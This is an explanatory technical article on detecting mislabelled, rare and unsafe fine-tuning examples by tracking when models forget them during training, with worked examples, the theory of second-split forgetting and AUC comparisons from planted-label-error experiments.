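# Using forgetting during training to find and filter bad examples in fine-tuning data

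## What it means for a model to forget a training example, and how it is measured

Example forgetting occurs when a machine-learning model answers a training example correctly at one point in training and incorrectly at a later point. Since 2018, researchers have recorded these reversals and used them to search datasets for examples that are mislabeled, are unusual, or teach a model something harmful. Someone who finds bad examples this way can remove them and retrain the model without reading the whole dataset.

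The simplest setting is classification. A labelled dataset pairs each input with a recorded answer, called its label, such as "truck" for a photograph or "positive" for a film review. A neural network assigns a probability to every possible label and predicts the most probable one. Training usually starts from random weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and corrects them in many small steps. Each step uses a mini-batch, a small random draw of examples, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded labels in that batch slightly more probable. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and an image classifier may need a hundred or more. Because every step adjusts the same weights, a step that helps one batch can undo part of what an earlier step did for another. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*,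 treated each mini-batch as a small task and asked how often a network forgets examples from one while it trains on the next.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, on a smaller dataset, to do a particular job. For a language model, the dataset usually consists of prompts and the answers the model should learn to give. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions crowd workers, user logs and other language models as sources of this data. Text scraped from the web contains whatever its writers put there. Often the model's developer doesn't choose the data. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes a business that fine-tunes a released model on its own customer-service conversations. If some of those conversations were abusive, the chatbot will probably learn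 to be abusive too, and an adversary could add harmful text on purpose. Well-kept benchmarks also contain errors. In CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, Toneva and colleagues found images that occur several times under different labels, including one labelled both "girl" and "baby".

An example can be hard to learn even when its label is correct. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) divide hard examples into mislabelled, rare and complex ones. A mislabelled example is recorded with the wrong label or answer. A rare example has a correct label but belongs to a group with very few members in the dataset. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, illustrate rarity with chairs. An ordinary chair has many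 close neighbours in the data, a rocking chair has a few, and an iron throne has almost none. A complex example also has a correct label and belongs to a well-represented group, but that group is harder to learn than the others because it requires a more complicated rule or more data. Maini and colleagues do not define complexity precisely in mathematical terms. Their example is a dataset that mixes handwritten digits with colour photographs, where the photographs are the complex examples.

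Abusive chat replies fit this scheme less well. The log accurately records what somebody typed, and the reply is "wrong" only as an answer for a model to imitate.

A good filter would remove mislabelled examples and keep rare ones, which may be the only examples of their kind in the training data. But both are hard for a network to learn, and Maini and colleagues observe that most existing measures of difficulty give them similar scores.

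### Losing an example, losing a skill, and unlearning on purpose

Most writing about forgetting in neural networks concerns catastrophic forgetting, the loss of a whole ability when a model trains on something new, rather than the forgetting of a single example. Catastrophic forgetting is still common in fine-tuned language models. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, an open language model, before and after fine-tuning for nutrition questions. When a query was unrelated to food, 99.6% of the original model's responses acknowledged this, compared with 10.7% of the fine-tuned model's. *CapTrack* (2026) breaks such losses down by ability and reports drops of up to 29.4% in multilingual robustness for Llama models after instruction fine-tuning.

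These figures are averages over many test questions, so they can hide changes in individual answers. A model that loses fifty facts and picks up fifty others has the same accuracy as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question, and counts the questions that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. This is similar to how example forgetting is counted, except that the questions come from public benchmarks rather than the training data, and the models are compared at only two points, before and after a stage of training. The paper also subtracts the share of changes that guessing alone would produce. Two models that guess at random between two options will show a right-to-wrong change on a quarter of the questions (one half times one half),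 although neither knew any of the answers.

Machine unlearning, by contrast, is deliberate. An engineer picks out data that a model should no longer reproduce and trains the model to lose it while keeping the rest, so success is measured with two scores, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. In a test with a small Llama model in *Learning What to Forget* (2026), an established method called NPO lowered the forget-set score from 0.727 to 0.100, as intended, but also lowered the retain-set score from 0.737 to 0.644.

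Researchers can use example forgetting to check data without introducing a new task or deliberately making the network forget. The examples may all belong to one task, and the researchers only track which ones the network forgets and when.

### Counting forgetting events

Write y(i) for the recorded label of example i, and ŷ(i, t) for the network's prediction after t steps of training. Toneva and colleagues define

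acc(i, t) = 1 if ŷ(i, t) = y(i), and 0 otherwise.

Example i undergoes a forgetting event when acc(i, t) > acc(i, t + 1), meaning that the network's prediction matches the recorded label at one check but not at the next. The opposite change, from 0 to 1, is a learning event. An example's forgetting count is its number of forgetting events in one training run. An unforgettable example is one that the network learns at some point and never forgets afterwards in that run. If the recorded label is wrong, a network that forgets the example may well be giving the true answer.

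Taken literally, the definition calls for a check of every example after every update. With 50,000 images and mini-batches of 100, that means 500 updates per epoch and 25 million predictions, where training itself needs 50,000. Toneva and colleagues therefore check an example only when it turns up in a mini-batch. Their algorithm stores two numbers per example, the result of its last check and its running count, and both start at zero. Each round then has four steps:

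1. Draw a mini-batch, and compare the network's prediction for each example in it with the recorded label.
2. Wherever the last check was right and this one is wrong, add one to the example's count.
3. Store the new result as the last check.
4. Update the weights on the batch.

The predictions in step 1 add almost no computation, since the network has to compute them for the update anyway. Checking before the update matters because the network has usually trained on hundreds of other batches since it last trained on the example. The check therefore measures what the network has retained rather than the immediate effect of training on the example.

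The shortcut misses cases where the network forgets an example after one check and relearns it before the next. Each recorded drop between two checks means the network forgot the example at least once in between, so the recorded count is a lower bound on the true count.

Some of the recorded reversals may be noise. To estimate how many, Toneva and colleagues applied the original network's weight updates, shuffled, to a copy of the network, so the copy's steps were realistic in size but random in direction. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, the copy forgot no example more than twice. A high count is therefore unlikely to be an accident, and counts agree well between runs with different random seeds. A count of one or two could still be noise. The control is imperfect because a network that learns nothing gets few examples right and so has few to forget.

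*MEST* (2021), a framework for training networks on small devices, defines forgetting events by comparing one epoch with the next, which is easier to follow by hand. Here are four invented records from an eight-epoch run, with a 1 for each epoch in which the network gets the example right and a 0 otherwise.

| Example | Epochs 1 to 8 | Forgetting count | Unforgettable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 01111111 | 0 | Yes |
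| Wavering | 01010111 | 2 | No |
| Late | 00000011 | 0 | Yes |
| Stubborn | 00000000 | 0 | No, never learned |

The network learns the wavering example in epoch 2, forgets it in epoch 3, relearns it in epoch 4, forgets it again in epoch 5 and retains it from epoch 6, which makes two forgetting events. The steady, late and stubborn examples all have a count of zero, so the count can't distinguish them, although the network learns the steady example almost immediately, the late one near the end of training and the stubborn one never. The late example qualifies as unforgettable even though the network gets it right in only two epochs.

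Toneva and colleagues partly solve this problem by sorting examples that the network never learns as if they had been forgotten infinitely often. This ranks never-learned examples as the most suspicious, but an example learned late and never forgotten still ties with one learned early and never forgotten. Such ties are common. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training examples were unforgettable in all five runs that Toneva and colleagues compared, as were 31.3% on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues suspect that many mislabelled examples have low forgetting counts, because a network often learns a wrong label so late that few epochs remain to forget it.

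The convention also assumes that never-learned examples are among the most suspicious. Evidence from Xue and colleagues suggests that this may not hold for language models.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned several models on ten datasets and, once training had converged, turned each training example into a multiple-choice question. On average, 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned, meaning that the model picked the right option in fewer than a fifth of repeated attempts. Noisy or conflicting annotation was one of five causes. Others included knowledge that the model lacked before fine-tuning, and patterns too rare or too intricate for the amount of training. The model had learned some of the 15.3% earlier in training and later forgotten them, which a single test at the end cannot detect.

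High counts are also ambiguous. *DataCLUE* (2021), a benchmark for cleaning text datasets, uses them to find probable label errors to delete or correct. But it warns that often-forgotten examples can also be hard ones whose deletion loses information, and it leaves open how to tell the two apart. It also defines forgetting more loosely, as a prediction error after the first correct prediction. Read literally, this definition would give the record 01000000 a count of six instead of one.

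### Forgetting against a second half of the data

Maini and colleagues split training into two stages. They randomly divide a dataset into equal halves, A and B, and train a network on A until it has completed five epochs at 100% accuracy, or for at most 100 epochs. They then train the same network on B alone, with the same settings, and test it on A after every epoch. B is called the reference set, and training on it is what can make the network forget examples from A. Because the network no longer trains on A in this stage, it remembers an example from A only if what it learns from B reinforces that example or at least doesn't interfere with it.

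Each example in A receives two numbers. Its first-split learning time is the earliest epoch of training on A from which the network always classifies it correctly:

fslt(i) = the smallest T such that ŷ(i, t) = y(i) for all t ≥ T, while training on A.

Its second-split forgetting time is the earliest epoch of the further training on B from which the network never classifies it correctly again:

ssft(i) = the smallest T such that ŷ(i, t) ≠ y(i) for all t ≥ T, while training on B.

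Suppose the four invented examples all belong to A. After eight epochs, the network still hasn't learned one of them, so that example has no learning time yet. The method continues training until the network gets every example right, so suppose it learns this one at epoch 11. The second stage might then look like this.

| Example | Learning time on A | Epochs 1 to 8 on B | Forgetting time |
|---|---|---|---|
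| Steady | 2 | 11111111 | None |
| Wavering | 6 | 11101111 | None |
| Late | 7 | 11111100 | 7 |
| Stubborn | 11 | 01000000 | 3 |

The network misclassifies the wavering example in epoch 4 but then gets it right again, so that example has no forgetting time. It gets the stubborn example wrong straight away, right in epoch 2, and wrong from epoch 3 onward, so the forgetting time is epoch 3. The late and stubborn examples were both slow to learn, but their forgetting times are four epochs apart. Maini and colleagues propose that a network forgets mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones not at all. If so, the stubborn example is probably mislabelled and the late one is probably just rare. These records are invented, so they can't show that the pattern holds.

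Classifying generated text as right or wrong is too coarse a way to measure forgetting, so Zhao and colleagues use a forgetting rate. This is the drop in word overlap between the model's output and the training answer after further training on other data.

Training on A and then B scores only the examples in A, which is half of the dataset. Scoring B requires starting again from fresh weights, training on B and then continuing on A. With 50,000 images split evenly and 100 epochs per stage, each order processes 5 million examples, counting repeats, which is as many as an ordinary 100-epoch run on the full dataset. Scoring the whole dataset therefore requires two full training runs in addition to the one that produces the final model. Forgetting counts require only one additional run, because a single ordinary run covers every example.

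Early stopping lowers these figures, and an engineer who already has a trusted reference set can skip the swap by training on all the suspect data first, then on the reference set. Without a trusted set, the reference is the other half of the same unchecked data, errors included. The computation must also be repeated for every new dataset, because methods of this family need a complete training run for each task, as *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) points out. That hardly matters for the small networks of Maini and colleagues, which fit on one consumer graphics card, but it might for a large language model.

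### Rival scores, and how to grade them

Learning time is unstable because it depends on a single epoch. If the network got the steady example wrong just once more, in epoch 7 (01111101), its learning time would rise from 2 to 8. Jiang and colleagues found that measures summed over the whole run are more stable. Cumulative accuracy is the number of epochs in which the network gets an example right, and the same error lowers it only from 7 to 6. For the original steady, wavering, late and stubborn records it is 7, 5, 2 and 0, so it separates all four after one ordinary run. Cumulative confidence is the sum of the probabilities that the network gives to the recorded label in each epoch, so a wrong prediction that gives this label 45% adds more than one that gives it 1%. Maini and colleagues also use cumulative accuracy in the second stage, where they count the epochs on B in which the network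 still gets an example from A right.

These sums measure difficulty, which has several causes. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the consistency score, which takes much more computation. It is the rate at which networks classify an example correctly after training on random portions of the dataset that leave it out. For CIFAR-10, they trained 2,000 networks for each size of portion. Learning speed in ordinary training tracked the score very closely, which helps anyone who can't train thousands of networks. But the lowest-ranked examples included ambiguous images and correctly labelled but unusual ones, such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle, as well as apparently mislabelled images.

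To test how well a score detects errors, researchers need data in which they know which examples are bad, usually because they added the errors themselves. The most common measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen bad example as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank good examples as more suspect than bad ones.

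AUC evaluates the whole ranking, but cleaning a dataset requires choosing a cutoff and deleting the examples beyond it. Precision, recall and F1 evaluate a filter at a given cutoff. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled, and a filter flags 150 examples, 75 of which are mislabelled. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, here 75 out of 150, or 50%. Recall is the share of bad examples that the filter flags, here 75 out of 100, or 75%. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.6 in this example.

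Precision depends heavily on how common the errors are. The filter in this example wrongly flags one good example in twelve. If 100 of 10,000 examples are mislabelled, it still catches 75 of the mislabelled ones but also flags 825 good ones. Precision falls from 50% to about 8% and F1 to 0.15, while recall stays the same and AUC need not change. Experimenters tend to plant many errors, so the precision they measure does not carry over to a dataset with one error in a hundred. Maini and colleagues mislabelled 10% of their data, Toneva and colleagues 20%, and Zhao and colleagues made half of theirs unsafe by default.

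AUC, precision, recall and F1 also count every false alarm equally, however much the model needs the example. Deleting the 75 good examples that the filter flagged by mistake does little harm if they are near-copies of thousands of other truck photographs, but if they are the dataset's only pictures of rocking chairs, the model has none left to learn from. All four scores are the same in both cases.

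## Theory: why a wrong label should be forgotten sooner than a rare example

Rare examples can matter more to a model's accuracy than one would expect from their small number. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why with a mathematical model in which every class is a mixture of many groups. For example, photographs labelled "bird" show many species from many angles. A few groups are common and many are rare, so the group frequencies have a long tail. A dataset drawn from such a mixture contains many singletons, which are examples that are the only member of their group in the dataset.

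Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model gets it right after training on the whole dataset but would probably get it wrong if that example were left out. A model often has to memorize the label of a singleton, the only example of its group, because the rest of the data may give no clue to it. The benefit depends on how common the group is outside the dataset. If the group makes up about one case in n, where n is the size of the dataset, memorizing the singleton's label improves predictions for the whole group. If the group is far rarer than that, memorizing the label adds almost nothing to accuracy. A single example isn't enough to determine which kind of group it came from, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize the labels of both kinds of singleton.

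Failing to memorize rare examples can raise a model's error rate substantially. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, the only ones drawn from their group. A model that guessed among ten classes on every singleton would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

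Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, find that memorizing rare features can also help a model handle a new input that combines several of them, even if no training example did. They study a linear model that predicts a number from a few features at a time, some of which appear only once in training. For an input with t such features, the model's expected squared error is at most σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels.

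Feldman's argument extends to some wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, fitting it is still the best choice, even though the label will sometimes be wrong. But when a mislabelled example belongs to a large group, the other members reveal the correct label, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, describes mislabelled examples and useful rare ones as statistically indistinguishable at training time. That is a good description of singletons, but a mislabelled member of a large group differs from a rare example because it has neighbours that contradict its label. Second-split forgetting uses this difference.

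### The model behind the theorems

Maini and colleagues prove their results for data much simpler than photographs. Each example is a vector x of d numbers. Every group has k coordinates of its own, on which its members average μ, and they average zero on all the other coordinates. Random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is then added to each coordinate:

x = (mean of the group) + (noise).

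The overlap between two vectors is their dot product, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. No two groups share coordinates, so the overlap between any two group means is zero, which means they are orthogonal.

All members of a group have the same true label, +1 or −1. The first half of the data, A, contains two large groups, one mislabelled example from one of them, and one rare example whose group has no other member. The second half, B, contains only correctly labelled members of the two large groups. For the theory, Maini and colleagues define a complex example as one from a large group whose mean is smaller, so that noise hides more of the signal.

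The classifier is linear, with one weight per coordinate. It predicts +1 if the dot product w · x of the weights and the example is positive, and −1 if it is negative. An example's margin is w · x multiplied by the recorded label y. The margin is positive when the prediction matches the recorded label, and its magnitude grows with the model's confidence.

The theorems require the number of weights to exceed n² log n by a large constant factor, where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that means many millions of weights. With so many coordinates, the noise in one example hardly overlaps with the noise in any other. The classifier can therefore fit a wrong label by putting weight on that example's noise and still classify the rest of the group correctly.

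Training minimizes the exponential loss, which is the sum of exp(−margin) over all examples. Each step of gradient descent adds to the weights, for every example j in the training data,

η · exp(−margin of j) · y(j) · x(j),

where η is the learning rate. An example labelled +1 thus pushes the weights towards itself and an example labelled −1 pushes them away. The push fades as the model becomes more confident about the example.

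Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that if some set of weights can classify every training example correctly, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution. This solution keeps the boundary between the two labels as far as possible from the closest examples. It depends only on the current training data, so a model that trained on B forever would end up with the same direction as one that had never seen A. But convergence is extremely slow, because the weights grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 only doubles that logarithm.

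### How overlap determines what the model forgets

In the second stage, every update is a weighted sum of examples from B. After t steps the weights are therefore

w(t) = w(A) + Σ β(j, t) · y(j) · x(j),

where w(A) holds the weights at the end of the first stage, the sum runs over B, and β(j, t) is the total push from example j so far. It is never negative. The margin of an old example i from A has then changed by

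Σ β(j, t) · y(i) · y(j) · (x(i) · x(j)).

If i and j overlap and have the same recorded label, the term for j is positive and helps the model remember i. If they overlap but have different labels, the term is negative. If they barely overlap, it is close to zero.

The mislabelled example overlaps with every member of its group in B, and they all have the opposite label. Their terms are all negative and add up, so training on B pulls the example towards its true label. The rare example overlaps with B only through random noise. Some of its terms are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel and its margin drifts.

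In an invented example, each photograph has three coordinates and a label of +1 for "chair" or −1 for "not a chair". The first coordinate measures the features of ordinary chairs, the second those of iron thrones, and the third an odd shadow in one photograph. In A, ordinary chairs are (1, 0, 0) and the only throne is (0, 1, 0), all labelled +1. The mislabelled example is an ordinary chair with the shadow, (1, 0, 2), labelled −1. The maximum-margin weights are (1, 1, −1), which give all of these examples a margin of exactly 1. The negative weight on the shadow fits the wrong label.

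The model now trains on three correctly labelled chairs from B: (1, 0.2, −0.1), (1, −0.4, 0.2) and (1, 0.2, 0.1). To keep the sums easy, suppose each adds half of its vector to the weights.

| Stage | Weights | Margin of mislabelled chair | Margin of throne |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | (1, 1, −1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After first chair from B | (1.5, 1.1, −1.05) | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| After second | (2.0, 0.9, −0.95) | −0.1 | 0.9 |
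| After third | (2.5, 1.0, −0.9) | −0.7 | 1.0 |

After two updates the model has forgotten the wrong label and classifies the mislabelled chair as a chair, while the throne's margin has hardly changed. Training on a second large group of objects that aren't chairs would leave both margins unchanged, apart from noise, because that group would have its own coordinates.

In the general case, Maini and colleagues find that the two margins after t steps on B are roughly

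mislabelled: log T + noise − k · μ² · P(t)

rare: log T + noise,

where T is the length of the first stage and P(t) is the total push so far from the members of the mislabelled example's group. Both examples start from about the same margin because both are support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary. The only systematic difference is the last term in the first line.

### The two theorems

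One theorem concerns an intermediate moment. With high probability, there is a point during training on B at which the model has already flipped its prediction for the mislabelled example but still classifies the rare one correctly. To prove it, Maini and colleagues look for the moment when the pull on the mislabelled example has grown to twice its starting margin. Apart from noise, its margin is then about −log T, while the rare example's is still about log T. They then show that the noise is unlikely to be large enough to reverse either prediction. For each example, the chance of failure is at most

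c₀ · exp(−k²μ²Δ² / (cσ²d)) + c₁ · exp(−cd),

where Δ is the largest share of the total push that comes from the mislabelled example's group, about one half if the two large groups are similar, and the c's are constants. If the signal occupies a fixed fraction of the coordinates, this bound shrinks exponentially as the number of coordinates grows. The constants are unknown, however, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how many epochs to train for.

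The other theorem describes unlimited training on B. The model forgets both the mislabelled and the rare example, but not the complex one. For the mislabelled example, the chance that the model still predicts the wrong recorded label is at most exp(−cm⁴/d), where m is the length of the group's mean vector divided by σ. (The formal statement has m² instead of m⁴, but the proof yields m⁴, and the paper's condition for the bound to vanish requires m⁴.) The chance of an error on the complex example has the same kind of bound, with a smaller m. For this theorem, Maini and colleagues assume that the large groups in B are complex, so they don't prove what happens when simple and complex groups compete.

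For the rare example, the chance of an error approaches one half. The margin it had after the first stage stays the same size while the accumulated noise keeps growing, so the noise eventually determines the prediction. "Forgotten" therefore has two meanings. The model ends up giving the mislabelled example its true label, but its predictions for rare examples become effectively random, so about half of them would still be right.

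This suggests a check that the theorems don't include. If a model forgets an example and predicts the same alternative label for it across several random splits of the data, the example is more likely to be mislabeled than rare. If the predicted label varies between splits, the example is more likely to be rare. The check would be weak with only two possible labels, because any prediction that differs from the given label has to be the other one.

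Maini and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten classes and the same kind of data. The network forgot the mislabelled examples quickly, forgot the rare ones slowly and never forgot the complex ones, as the theorems predict. The theorems assume a sufficiently small learning rate, but Maini and colleagues report that at very low rates nearly all examples became indistinguishable by forgetting time, presumably because the updates were too small in total to separate them.

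### Theory for nonlinear networks

Most networks in use are not linear. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network, a small network of a type used to classify images. Each input combines random noise with a signal that depends on the true label, and some of the labels are flipped. Under certain conditions on the strength of the signal, the network goes through two phases during training. In the first, it fits all the correctly labelled examples and predicts the true labels of the mislabelled ones. In the second, it fits some of the wrong labels by memorizing the noise in those examples.

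So the nonlinear network, too, fits wrong labels through details specific to each example rather than features the group shares. Further training on clean data would probably strengthen the shared signal and override these labels, but the paper proves nothing about a second stage of training, and its data contains no rare groups. The result also supports Maini and colleagues' suspicion that networks learn many wrong labels too late to forget them often.

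*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyzes a training method that adds random label noise. In its analysis, the memorized noise eventually stays within a constant range while the signal keeps growing. This is also consistent with shared features building up while details peculiar to one example don't, although the analysis again covers only one stage.

Wrong labels may also make a network forget good examples. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) reports that a model begins to forget its training data when it starts to fit mislabelled examples, and that this forgetting peaks and then declines. The overlap argument could explain this, because an update that fits "not a chair" to one chair also lowers the margins of other chairs. If this is right, some forgetting events in ordinary training are side effects of errors elsewhere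 in the data, so they are weak evidence about the forgotten example.

### When the assumptions fail

The overlap formula uses recorded labels, not true ones, so it predicts whether an example disagrees with similar examples in the reference set. Under the theorems' assumptions, only mislabelled examples disagree. Unless a source is named, the predictions below are inferences from the formula, not proven or tested results.

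**Random errors in the second half.** Suppose one in ten members of a group in B has a flipped label. If the model starts with a margin of 1 on the correct examples and −1 on the flipped ones, exponential loss gives each flipped example about 7.4 times the weight of a correct one. For every nine correct examples pushing towards the true label with a total weight of 9, one flipped example pushes against them with a weight of 7.4. This leaves a net push of 1.6 towards the true label, compared with 10 if all the labels were correct. The net push should recover as the model fits the flipped examples through their fingerprints. The result for unlimited training probably still holds too, since Maini and colleagues took its main bound from earlier work by Niladri Chatterji and Philip Long that allows for some wrong labels.

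Filtering by forgetting can miss a labelling error that appears in both A and B. Suppose an annotator labelled every stool "table". The stools in B then have the same wrong label as the similar stools in A, so training on B reinforces the error. The model never forgets the mislabelled stools in A, and the filter keeps them. If the annotator mislabelled only 70% of the stools, the result should be worse, because the model would tend to forget the 30% with correct labels and the filter would delete those.

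A random split does little to prevent this. If an error occurs in five examples, each of them has at least one companion in the other half in about 15 out of 16 splits. The same is true of a rare group with five correctly labelled members, where it is useful because the companions help the model remember the group. But the method then can't distinguish the consistent error from the rare group. A trusted reference set would solve the first problem if it contains correctly labelled stools.

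The theorems assume that the mislabelled example belongs to a large group. Maini and colleagues also simulated mislabelling members of rare groups. The network forgot these examples about as slowly as correctly labelled rare ones, and its predictions for them generally didn't flip during the run. The overlap argument implies this result, because B contains hardly any examples that could correct those predictions.

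This failure could be common outside simulations. According to Feldman, the mislabelled examples in most benchmark datasets are relatively atypical. If so, many natural errors resemble the case in which second-split forgetting doesn't work. Experiments that flip labels at random would then make the method look better than it is, because most of the flipped examples belong to large groups.

Real groups share features, and a rare example may share them with its own class or with another. A rocking chair has much in common with ordinary chairs, so training on B should help the model remember it even if B contains no rocking chairs. An iron throne might have more in common with statues. If it overlaps with statues half as much as statues overlap with each other, and shares nothing with the chairs in B, each update on a statue lowers the throne's margin half as much as it lowers the margin of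 a statue mislabelled as a chair. With a starting margin of 1 and updates of one half, as in the example above, the mislabelled statue's margin reaches zero after two updates and the throne's after four. The throne's label is correct, but the model now forgets it steadily rather than by chance, and ends up with a confident wrong answer instead of a random one. Something similar may explain why a network in Maini and colleagues' experiments soon forgot correctly labelled planes with green backgrounds.

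**Errors between similar classes.** Maini and colleagues flip labels at random, but people more often confuse things that look alike. Take a stool labelled "chair", and suppose that stools overlap with chairs 60% as much as with other stools. If B contains equal numbers of stools and chairs, and they pull equally hard before overlap is taken into account, the stools pull the example towards its true label with a strength of 1, while the chairs pull it towards the wrong label with a strength of 0.6. The net pull of 0.4 is weaker than the 0.5 acting on the throne, so in this case the model would forget the throne, which is rare but correctly labelled, before the mislabelled stool.

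## Experiments with planted label errors

The most direct test of a forgetting score is to change some labels in a dataset and check where the changed examples rank. Toneva and colleagues tested forgetting counts this way in 2018. Maini and colleagues compared several scores this way in 2022 and reached a conflicting conclusion about forgetting counts.

Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and counted forgetting events for all 50,000 images. They used ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, which they trained for 200 epochs in their standard runs. The images it forgot most often had changed labels, and no image with a changed label was unforgettable. The network also forgot these images much more often than it forgot the same images under their original labels. The pictures were identical, so the changed labels must have caused the extra forgetting.

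Another experiment left the labels unchanged and added random noise to 20% of the images. The noise had ten times the spread of the original pixel values. The forgetting counts resembled those for wrong labels, so an engineer can't tell from a high count whether the label or the image is at fault.

The results appear as histograms, without an AUC or a precision, so they don't show how well the forgetting count would work as a filter. Flagging every example that wasn't unforgettable would have caught all the changed labels in this experiment. But it would probably also have flagged a large share of the good examples, because even without planted errors only 31.3% of CIFAR-10 was unforgettable in all five runs.

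### Seven scores on five datasets

Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in both halves of each dataset to a random wrong class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Imagenette (photographs in ten easily distinguished classes) and the first ten classes of EMNIST, an extension of MNIST. They usually trained ResNet-9, a smaller relative of ResNet-18. For CIFAR-100 they used ResNet-18 and cut the second-stage learning rate by a factor of ten, so the CIFAR-100 column isn't strictly comparable with the others.

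Because the reference set contained errors too, these experiments are a harder test of second-split forgetting than the theorems cover.

The table gives the AUC of each score. "Stage one" is training on the first half of the data, and "stage two" is further training on the second half. The joint score combines an example's rank by learning time with its rank by forgetting time.

| Score | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | EMNIST |
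|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting count | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.377 | 0.300 | 0.386 |
| First-split learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.973 | 0.700 | 0.987 |
| Cumulative accuracy, stage one | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.899 | 0.990 |
| Cumulative confidence, stage one | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.860 | 0.984 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.997 | 0.865 | 0.987 |
| Cumulative accuracy, stage two | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.998 | 0.885 | 0.989 |
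| Joint score | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.926 | 0.997 |

Forgetting time outperforms all the alternative baselines only on Imagenette, although Maini and colleagues write in the caption to these figures that it does so on every dataset. Cumulative confidence is better on CIFAR-10, and cumulative accuracy from stage one is better on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and EMNIST. In their introduction, they give the range of the stage-one scores on CIFAR-10 as 0.58 to 0.90, which leaves out the 0.947 for cumulative confidence.

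Some of these gaps are tiny. The 0.001 difference on MNIST, for example, is probably meaningless, especially as the table has no margins of error. The gap on CIFAR-100 is larger (0.899 against 0.865), but the reduced learning rate may have worsened forgetting time's result on that dataset.

Forgetting time is still a good detector, and it is far better than learning time on the photograph datasets. It also seems to contain information that the stage-one scores lack, because the joint score has the highest AUC on four datasets and ties for the highest on MNIST. Its AUC gain over the best stage-one score ranges from zero on MNIST to 0.045 on Imagenette.

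It is less clear whether this justifies a second stage of training, because the stage-one scores in the table come from networks trained on only half of the data. An engineer who wanted only cumulative accuracy would train once on the full dataset, where each mislabelled image has twice as many correctly labelled neighbours to offset its wrong label. I expect this would improve the score, but the table doesn't include the comparison.

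### Why the two papers disagree about forgetting counts

In the 2022 results, forgetting counts come last on every dataset, and on three of them the AUC is below 0.5. On those three, the network tended to forget mislabelled examples less often than good ones. Treating the least forgotten examples as the most suspect would raise the AUC from 0.300 to 0.700 on CIFAR-100 but lower it from 0.781 to 0.219 on Imagenette. An engineer with real data and no planted errors to check against wouldn't know whether to delete the most or the least forgotten examples.

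Forgetting counts perform poorly because of how they summarize the training record. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) divide detection methods into four components: a model, a measurement taken from it, a set of models or training checkpoints to measure, and a rule for combining the results. Forgetting counts and cumulative accuracy can differ only in the combining rule. On CIFAR-10, with only that rule changed, forgetting counts had an AUC of 0.580 and cumulative accuracy had an AUC of 0.900.

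Maini and colleagues hypothesize that the forgetting count detects label errors poorly because the network learns wrong labels late, which leaves little time to forget them. They add that Jiang and colleagues had also found the count unreliable for detecting errors. The MNIST and EMNIST results fit the hypothesis well. On both datasets, learning time has an AUC of at least 0.973, so the network learned most of the wrong labels later than the good ones, and the forgetting count has an AUC below 0.4.

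CIFAR-100 fits less well, because the count does worst of all there even though learning time separates the errors only moderately. This may be partly because networks often forget good examples too. Toneva and colleagues found that only 7.62% of examples in unaltered CIFAR-100 were unforgettable, and the counts resembled those for CIFAR-10 with a fifth of its labels changed more than those for unaltered CIFAR-10.

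Their data also contains some evidence against the hypothesis. Among training examples without planted errors, the network tended to forget an example more often if it first learned it later (rank correlation 0.56). This evidence isn't conclusive, because mislabeled examples may behave differently from hard but correctly labeled ones.

Several differences between the experiments could also have contributed. Neither paper tests them, so what follows is inference.

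A 200-epoch run gives the network 200 chances to forget each example. Maini and colleagues stopped training after five epochs at 100% accuracy, which could make a run much shorter. If the network learned the last wrong label in epoch 40, the run would end in epoch 44, leaving almost no time to forget that label.

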